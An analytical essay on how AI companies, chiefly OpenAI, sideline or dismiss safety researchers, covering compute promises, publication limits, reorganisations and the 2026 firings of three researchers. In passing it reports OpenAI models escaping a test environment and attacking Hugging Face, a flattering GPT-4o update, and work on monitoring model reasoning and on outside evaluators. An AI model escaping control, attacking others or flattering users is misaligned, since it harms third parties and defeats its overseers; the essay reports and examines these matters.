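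Scandinaro now works on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. This job is narrower than his old one, but not marginal. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, and that the company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Scandinaro may end up with more leverage than he had before if he can see how that system works and object before anyone builds the next version, but he will have less if he only writes about its implications.

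The timing looks bad for OpenAI because, weeks before the split, its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After such an incident, a company might be expected to strengthen the team responsible for catastrophic risks. But senior commercial staff were evidently vulnerable too. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer also announced their departures in August, and a source told Axios that insiders saw the exits as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

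### What the checks show

| Case | Known dissent | Timing | Colleagues | Change in powers | Company's reason | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whittaker, 2019 | Yes | Reversed earlier permission | Crawford kept both roles, at Microsoft | Told to give up AI Now or Google | Changing needs | No |
| Stapleton, 2019 | Yes | About two months after walkout | Unknown | Demotion, later reversed | Changing needs | No |
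| Bengio, 2021 | Yes | About two months after his public objection | Other ethics teams moved | Lost one team | One leader for responsible AI | Unknown |
| LeCun, 2025 | Yes, for years | After a weak model release | Whole AI operation reorganised | Same title, less central | New strategy | Unclear; left within months |
| Achiam, 2026 | Yes | Four months after criticism | All seven staff moved | Lost team | "Routine reorganisation" | Apparently |
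| Mądry, 2024 | No record | Days before senators' letter | Unknown | Lost Preparedness, gained research role | Important new project | Unknown |
| Candela, 2025 | No record | As new risk rules neared completion | Team's work spread out | Gave up management | His own interests | Yes |
| Preparedness, 2026 | No record | Weeks after models' escape | Commercial leaders left too | Work divided by risk | "Streamlining"; denies disbanding team | Unknown |

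Stapleton's case is the strongest evidence of sidelining here, because a known dissenter lost powers against her will and Google backed down when challenged. Whittaker's is nearly as strong. Both cases rest largely on the women's own accounts, though, and Google never explained in detail why it wanted either change.

The moves that mattered most for safety look less like punishment than some others do. Mądry's reassignment may have removed more authority from OpenAI's safety staff than Achiam's did, but someone looking only for retaliation would miss it because Mądry had no recorded quarrel with anyone.

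### Does spreading safety staff across teams give them more influence?

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in 2024, and in July 2026 it put safety and research under one executive, Mia Glaese. Both times it said that safety work benefits from being closer to the rest of its research. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Zeff reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen also said that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

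There is a sensible argument for moving researchers from a central team into product teams. People can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. Researchers who sit with the engineers see a problem while it is still easy to fix, and may be friends with the person who has to fix it. The Next Web points out that many security departments have moved their specialists into product teams for this reason.

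Critics cited in TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* argue that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less leverage to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately. Jain reports to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. If Jain wants to delay a model and the researchers don't, Glaese can settle the matter before it reaches the Safety Advisory Group. A researcher who is the only safety specialist on a product team also has no colleagues there to back up an objection, and the manager who wants to ship the product may be the one who rates her work.

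Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of influence. Suppose a company's safety staff find 60 small problems and two serious ones in a year. As a central team, they get engineers to fix 20% of the small problems and have a 30% chance of delaying a launch over each serious one. If they are spread across product teams instead, they get 50% of the small problems fixed, but the chance of each delay falls to 10%. Fixes rise from 12 to 30 a year, while expected delays fall from 0.6 to 0.2. The company could truthfully report that its safety staff were getting more than twice as many problems fixed, even though they had become less likely to delay a dangerous launch.

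OpenAI's record gives a few clues about which effect is larger. In early August 2026, about a week after the reported split, the company slowed development of its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold that OpenAI considered critical. The new arrangement evidently did not prevent a delay, but OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision, and the old team may have designed or run the tests behind it.

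The earlier attempt is less encouraging. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update within weeks of spreading out Candela's responsibilities in the spring of 2025. The testers who had doubts about the update worked close to the product, as integration intends, but the company overruled them. This shows that being present early doesn't guarantee much influence, though not that the reorganisation caused the mistake, since the testers weren't Preparedness staff. OpenAI's decision to hire a new head of preparedness less than a year later suggests that it saw some value in having one person in charge, though it may just have had more work by then.

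Spreading people out also makes it harder to see who is responsible. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. Dividing the work among more teams could make this worse unless somebody keeps a shared list of the promises and who is working on them.

Integration can help only if the specialists stay. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who left OpenAI around the time Superalignment's leaders resigned or in the following months. Agarwal, whose group had taken over oversight of preparedness, left in July 2026. David Robinson left that autumn, blaming the company's culture and its unsafe approach to developing AI, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. Some of these people would have left anyway for better offers. But dissolving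 a specialist's team gives her one less reason to stay, and if she leaves, the company loses whatever she knew that nobody wrote down.

OpenAI could easily test Chen's claim by comparing its launches before and after July 2026 on how far ahead safety staff first saw the plans, how often they asked for a delay, and how often they got one. The Next Web suggests watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or outsiders discover it. An announcement would be welcome, but on its own it wouldn't show whether a safety researcher had asked for the pause, or how many earlier requests the company had refused.

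## Cutting critics off from resources, information and publication

A company can take away what a critic needs to do the job without changing the critic's title, boss or salary. A safety researcher needs computing power for experiments, colleagues to help run them, information about the company's plans, and permission to publish the results. OpenAI's Superalignment team ran short of computing power soon after the company publicly promised it plenty.

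### The promise to the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and gave it four years to solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Leike called this "not a small amount" at the time, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

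Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that OpenAI never explained to the team how it would calculate the promised 20%. One person familiar with the team's work suggested three possible readings of the promise, shown here as shares of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
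| 20% spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Most of it at the end | 1–2% | 1–2% | 1–2% | 14–17% |

On the last reading, the team could get almost nothing in its first year and still be on schedule. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team received only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If the magazine measured the share in the same way, that is roughly what the team was promised under the least generous reading. OpenAI dissolved the team before its first year ended, so it never reached the years when the larger share would have come.

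OpenAI's announcement introduced the new team and the compute in the same sentence, which suggests that the 20% was meant for that team. OpenAI also wrote that it expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their compute towards the 20%, but that interpretation would be strained.

### Refused requests

OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request extra compute, which the company called "flex." About six people told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests, even though the team's total never came close to the promised 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OODA Loop carried a similar account from a team member, who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a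 fraction of the promised compute.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and the team member may have been one of them. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The team still produced some research, including experiments published in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But the shortage delayed its more ambitious ideas and made its warnings less persuasive. A researcher who suspects that a safety method will fail on larger models needs chips to test it on one. If executives refuse to provide them, they can accurately say that the researcher has no evidence.

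The shortage probably also made threats to resign less effective. OpenAI was already preventing the team from running some experiments, so apart from bad publicity, it had less to lose if team members quit.

The shortage reportedly got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, which suggests a motive, but one of Kahn's sources said the team had struggled to get compute from the beginning. It's also unclear whether the executives who refused the requests sided with Altman. Sutskever later testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo against Altman came from Murati. In the memo, he also suggested that the board speak to McGrew.

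Competing priorities explain much of this. Capacity's *Wave of departures hits OpenAI* later reported that OpenAI had shifted resources from long-term research in general to ChatGPT, which had led senior researchers to leave. If OpenAI was cutting long-term research regardless of who did it, the team could have lost resources even if nobody in it had criticised anyone.

But the chip shortage is a poor excuse for breaking this promise. OpenAI knew about the shortage when it made the promise, which covered only compute the company had already secured.

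Another explanation is that the team lost its advocate. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute, and he stopped taking part after November. His absence could explain why a shortage that began early later grew worse, without anyone having punished the team. Sutskever's dissent would still have harmed his colleagues, most of whom had no vote on Altman's dismissal.

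### Sutskever after November 2023

In 2023 Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He voted to dismiss Altman, then voted to reinstate him five days later, after hundreds of employees had said they would leave. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

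He lost his board seat but formally remained an employee until May 2024. Kahn's sources denied reports that he was still leading the Superalignment team remotely. They said he never returned to work, had no access to the team's research and played no part in directing it.

Sutskever's sworn testimony adds only a little information about this period. In October 2025, a lawyer asked him whether he had any reason to question the integrity of the investigation into Altman's dismissal (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). The investigators had interviewed him, but he said he was "too removed from those procedures" to judge. When another lawyer asked why he had left OpenAI, he said he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company.

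Neither answer settles whether OpenAI shut Sutskever out or he chose to stay away. He may not have wanted to face colleagues who had just threatened to resign over his vote. Altman also had an obvious reason to keep his distance, since Sutskever, by his own account, had considered removing him for at least a year. Sutskever had some reason to be tactful under oath, because he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

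He lost most of his influence inside the company through his absence, whoever chose it. He could no longer see the team's results or argue for its budget. A threat to resign would also have given him less leverage than a year earlier, because OpenAI had already managed for months without him. At the trial he still described the team's work as "the most important work for the long term".

Sutskever's memo also shows how hard it is for a critic with limited information to build a case. He hid it from Altman because he feared that Altman would make the directors' discussions "disappear", and this secrecy made its claims hard to check. One section accused Altman of "subtle retaliation" after Murati gave him feedback. Sutskever never asked Diane Yoon about it, although the memo said she had attended meetings between Altman and Murati. He testified that it hadn't occurred to him to ask her, and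 that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The directors were short of information too. Tasha McCauley, who voted for the dismissal, testified that the board had not been confident it knew enough to make informed decisions, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud*. Even if an employee had brought the board a serious concern, its members might have had no reliable way to check it.

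### Losing the team

Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He also accused the company of letting safety take "a backseat to shiny products". He ended by telling the remaining employees that he was counting on them to change the company's culture (Goldman, 2024).

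Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI then disbanded the team and said it had moved the remaining members, about 25 people, into its broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and described their own approach, which relied much more on rigorous testing of models under development than on theories about controlling future ones.

This was a genuine disagreement about research, which could explain why executives preferred to use chips elsewhere. But if they had lost confidence in the team's approach, they could have said so and withdrawn the promise. Leaving it in place let OpenAI keep public credit for a commitment that, according to Kahn's sources, it was not honouring.

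Leike's resignation gave his warning a large audience, but it could not get the experiments done. His former colleagues had lost their leaders and shared budget, and any who wanted to continue the experiments had to persuade a new manager.

OpenAI broke up another team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage left. He had advised its executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. OpenAI moved the economists on his AGI Readiness team under its new chief economist and moved the others to other teams.

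This was probably not retaliation. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote warmly about his managers and said he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. He was also arranging to move some projects to Joshua Achiam's Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI later dissolved too.

The team's break-up was harder on people who wanted to stay. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI, testified that team members could look for other jobs at the company, but that she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She resigned. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that OpenAI also needed compute for its commercial products, according to Piedmont Exedra. Employees who are offered another job can keep their income, but they can't continue their research if none of the available jobs includes it.

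Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months before August 2024. Those who stayed may have become harder to replace individually, but they had fewer colleagues to check their results or support an objection. Fortune's sources also said that staff had only nine days to test the safety of the original GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. Such a short period makes it hard to prove that a model has a problem that takes longer to find.

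### Permission to publish

Brundage gave publication limits as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI. He wrote that so many people reviewed the company's work from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy and thought some constraints were reasonable, but for him the limits had "become too much".

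Economists from his former team were soon in a sharper dispute. Tom Cunningham, an economist and data scientist, left OpenAI in September 2025. WIRED reported that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that at least one other member of the team had also left. According to Futurism's *Closed Book*, four sources told WIRED that both departures were connected with the company's growing reluctance to publish unfavourable economic findings, including work on the jobs that AI might replace.

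OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes because it was "an actor in the world" and not just a research institution.

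Kwon may have meant that OpenAI should help solve the problems it finds, but an economist could also hear a hint to hold back bad news until the company has a solution to announce with it. The team's growth doesn't disprove the complaint, since a growing team can publish more papers overall and still hold back the unwelcome ones. A list of the studies the team proposed, with their main findings and what happened to each, would do much to settle the matter.

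Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. This put the economists' work under the executive responsible for OpenAI's relations with governments, who had good reason to worry about a paper predicting mass unemployment. Even if he blocked nothing, the economists could have noticed which topics caused trouble.

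The reports do not suggest that OpenAI placed special restrictions on Cunningham because of his views. If the same limits applied to the whole team, this was not sidelining in the strict sense, and commercial interest explains them at least as well as hostility to a critic. The limits could still weaken a dissenter, because outsiders can't check or act on an unpublished finding, and it doesn't improve its author's reputation with other employers.

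Cunningham evidently kept enough of his reputation to find other work in the field. He had co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT and now studies AI capabilities at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. Brundage expected to gain credibility by leaving, because people often dismiss urgent warnings from AI companies as hype. He also expected to lose access to some information about the most advanced systems.

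### Restrictions at other companies

Google has also restricted publication and access to information. In 2020 it clashed with Timnit Gebru over a paper on the risks of large language models, which managers wanted her to withdraw or publish without Google employees' names. In 2026 it told DeepMind staff little about the Pentagon contract that some of them opposed, though military secrecy and commercial confidentiality could explain much of this.

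The evidence from Anthropic is mixed and fairly thin. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large share of white-collar work. eWeek contrasted these warnings with OpenAI's caution, but they are little evidence of whether an Anthropic economist could publish a paper that contradicts him. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026), but his remark is too general to show that the company had refused him compute or blocked a paper.

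Anthropic has gone further in letting outsiders see its work. In autumn 2026 it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems. It told employees to share information with them, except in a few categories, such as the designs of its models, which it considered likely to leak. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

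Such arrangements could help a critic who has lost compute or a place in meetings, because an outside evaluator with access can repeat a test and report the result to people the critic no longer reaches. They help least when the critic's concern is about information the company withholds from the evaluator. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had warned colleagues that new model designs might make AI systems harder to understand or control. Even under Anthropic's more generous terms, an employee with the same worry could not have shown METR the design.

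## Dismissing critics, and the effect on colleagues who remain

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers who had warned it about new model designs. They lost all their access at once, and Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working closely with outsiders.

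### Who the researchers were

Recent AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer. People can read this "chain of thought" to see what a model is planning, as long as the model keeps writing its reasoning down. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, with Wang as a co-author, arguing that companies should preserve people's ability to read this reasoning.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni about their dismissal, described their careers. Korbak had worked at Anthropic. At OpenAI he co-wrote the company's safety strategy and studied why the reasoning of its newest models, known as Astra, had become harder to monitor. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and at OpenAI she co-led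 work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which a petition to slow AI development popularised that summer.

Their jobs brought them into close contact with outsiders. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak also argued inside the company that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, who was in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property.

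Balesni knew Greenblatt through a different project. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid models that reason without writing much down, and Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel with two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. According to Hindustan Times, he said that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

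OpenAI's leaders therefore knew what at least two of the three thought. The three had also posted their views publicly on social media, and the blogger thezvi collected the posts. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10%. Wang warned that speeding towards AI that improves itself was dangerous.

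OpenAI had tolerated these posts, which is weak evidence that it didn't dismiss the researchers for their opinions alone. Wang's support for pacing can't explain much either, since 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition. The three differed from most of their colleagues in combining strong criticism with regular outside contacts.

### From a leak to three dismissals

On September 1 the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff questioned several employees, including the three researchers. Balesni said they named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's Signal chats with him. On some of the researchers' phones, the staff found chats with Greenblatt that were set to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt denies leaking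 anything to The Information.

About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The table gives their accounts of what they heard, alongside OpenAI's later comments to reporters.

| | Reason given | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's later comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; use of "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job; nobody gave details or put anything in writing | Signal was not an approved channel, but this was not the only reason |
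| Balesni | Spoke too much to outside safety groups, which he took to imply a leak | Never shared the company's intellectual property | Same as for Korbak |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessed an executive's email | Had asked the IT department to end her access; opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |

The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two internal advisory bodies, and published it on October 8. They denied being the source for The Information's article, and said the article had undermined their own work on limits that companies could adopt together. They also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and wrote that nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them, so they had never had a chance to answer it.

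They asked OpenAI to keep a promise that Sam Altman made on September 12 to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to let safety staff go on talking openly with outside experts. They also wanted OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are." They did not ask for their jobs back.

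OpenAI answered the next day in a note from its research leaders, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) printed in full. They wrote that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

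OpenAI added a little more in private replies to journalists. KJZZ reported that the company told NPR the three had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

### What both sides accept, dispute and leave out

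Neither side disputes that OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR, that he used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, or that Wang's access to the executive's inbox began with the company's permission. They also agree that the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree most about the motive, but also about whether any confidential information reached an outsider and how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear. The researchers say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was working out its policies as it went along. OpenAI reportedly complained that Wang had accessed the inbox repeatedly, whereas she describes one accidental click.

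OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, who received it, which policies they broke or what the further breach of trust was. It also has not said who decided to dismiss them, who leaked the story about Astra, or what happened to the other employees its security staff questioned.

The deleted messages make these gaps harder to fill, because OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to prove whether the messages contained secrets. Korbak described disappearing messages as a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, which is plausible, but an investigator looking for a leak would still find them suspicious.

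The timing fits both accounts, because the dismissals came about a month after both the leak and METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which Associated Press (2026) dated to late August. The leak gave OpenAI a reason to question people who knew Greenblatt, whatever they thought about safety. But they knew him through their safety work, so an inquiry into outside contacts was likely to reach some of the employees most worried about safety. OpenAI could have dismissed three critics this way without anyone deciding to punish criticism. Balesni said part of him wished the cause were just "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

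OpenAI's vagueness counts against it somewhat. It gave the researchers different reasons, told them nothing in writing, and then referred in public to another offence without describing it. An employer with a pretext might behave this way, but so might a cautious employer that had three separate findings and could not explain them without revealing more about its models or staff.

The most useful comparison would be with other OpenAI researchers who deal with outside safety groups. The company says many of them do so productively. If some of them also used Signal with disappearing messages and kept their jobs, the case for a pretext would be much stronger, unless the three had done something worse.

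### Developments since the dismissals

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR or give outside evaluators much less access. However, on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. But these evaluators get much less access than an employee has.

METR will examine misbehaviour in one very large training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review some of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that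 none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

Apollo's terms matter most for a worried employee. Its six staff may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts them, they must involve the company before discussing anything substantial. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

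These terms give at least some employees a clearer rule than Korbak says he had, but they make it almost impossible to tell an assessor something in private. Wang said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

The terms also include some protection against a cover-up. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's statement, Apollo can say so publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

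The dismissals probably did not cause all of these limits. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were already negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He had asked his colleagues why they needed to negotiate at all, given what Altman had promised, and nobody had a good answer.

On October 29, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted a promise that it would not fire employees who share safety information. They asked for answers by November 13, but companies aren't required to answer such letters.

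The lawmakers' letter also mentioned an earlier warning, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees reportedly told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If this is accurate, OpenAI has had at least one recent chance to learn how useful a worried employee's warning can be.

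In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The suit is not about how OpenAI treats its staff, but it could bring more internal warnings to light, because the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring signs of danger and of having a culture that puts speed before safety.

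### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the security memo

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK noted at the time that it wasn't clear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner was the only source of the details that came out in June.

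He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he sent it to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning. He said the leak was a safety document that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive, which he regarded as normal practice. He also said OpenAI had told him that the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again.

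OpenAI said that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his departure. Izmailov's case gives this some support, since he lost his job over alleged leaks at the same time but had no publicly known quarrel with the leadership over security. But if Aschenbrenner's account is right, the document gave OpenAI grounds to punish him and the memo made the punishment harsher, so both explanations are partly true.

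Aschenbrenner's case may help explain OpenAI's silence in 2026. Thezvi pointed out that when OpenAI gave him a specific reason, he could repeat it in public, and it made the company look worse. An employer that has learned this will say less next time, whether or not it has a good reason for the dismissal.

### The dispute over adult content

In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called this "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

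The stated reason had nothing to do with her objection, so the two accounts overlap much less than in the other cases. Safety work can lead directly to a leak, but opposing a product doesn't lead anyone to discriminate against a colleague. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know when the complaint arose, what evidence supported it and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct. A company has legitimate reasons to keep such a file private, including the complainant's privacy, but it could also use those reasons to avoid scrutiny.

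### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google and Timnit Gebru disagreed about whether the company had dismissed her. During the dispute over her paper on language models in late 2020, she set managers several conditions, including that they tell her who had objected to the paper. She wrote that if Google could not meet them, she would work towards a leaving date. She also sent a group of colleagues an email critical of Google's diversity efforts.

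Google told Gebru it accepted her resignation immediately, and that her email to colleagues was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff she had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, and that the paper ignored relevant research.

Gebru's conditions gave Google an opportunity to choose the date of her departure and call it a resignation.

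Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru, openly criticised the company over Gebru's dismissal. In January 2021 Google suspended her access after she used a script to search her own work emails, reportedly for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. It dismissed her in February, saying she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

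Google may well have been right that Mitchell broke its security rules, and any company would worry about an employee copying private data. But she was apparently trying to document a grievance, and Google never said publicly whether it would have dismissed a manager who did the same thing for a less embarrassing purpose.

Aschenbrenner, Mitchell, Korbak and Balesni all lost their jobs over the handling of information. The rules are strict and broad, and safety researchers are unusually likely to break them because they need confidential evidence to support a warning and outside experts to check it. A company that looks hard enough can therefore find a real violation by many of its critics, but it would also find violations by people who have never criticised it if it investigated them.

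### What dismissal changes for the critic

A dismissed researcher loses access to models, data and meetings at once, and can no longer threaten to resign. The company loses too, as OpenAI did when it gave up its main technical contact with METR a month after METR's report, apparently without a long handover. An employer that accepts such a loss either considers the offence serious or has badly underestimated the loss.

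A dismissed critic does gain an audience. Within about a month of Korbak, Balesni and Wang losing their jobs, OpenAI's research leaders had replied to them publicly and members of Congress had written a letter about their case. When OpenAI announced its agreements with the assessors, all three publicly criticised the terms, which an employee could also have done, but at the risk of losing their salary.

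By forcing out Gebru, Google also drew far more attention to the paper it had objected to, which she co-wrote. The paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the best-known critiques of language models.

Former employees who are free to speak often cannot prove what they say, because confidentiality obligations usually continue after the job ends. The staff who signed the open letter of June 2024 wrote that such agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they gave few details about their concerns. The three researchers can likewise say that new model designs are dangerous, but publishing a design to prove it would confirm OpenAI's accusation.

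Dismissal also gives outsiders a reason to doubt the critic. A researcher who calls OpenAI's models unsafe while still working there is risking a career, whereas one it has just fired for misconduct has an obvious grudge, even if the claim is true. Wang said people inside the company were spreading vague rumours to discredit the three. She could no longer respond to the rumours on the company's internal channels.

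OpenAI said it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, but as thezvi observed, it would have said so even if it didn't mean it. The November agreements are better evidence of whether the letter succeeded, because they commit the company to something. They suggest that the letter did not get the researchers employee-like access, although the terms might have been worse without the publicity.

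### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

Colleagues draw different lessons from the October dismissals depending on whom they believe. Those who accept OpenAI's account will stop using Signal for work and take more care with confidential documents, which does no harm to safety. Those who accept the researchers' account may stop criticising the company or talking to auditors. Employees who don't know which account to believe may do all of these things, because that is the safest course.

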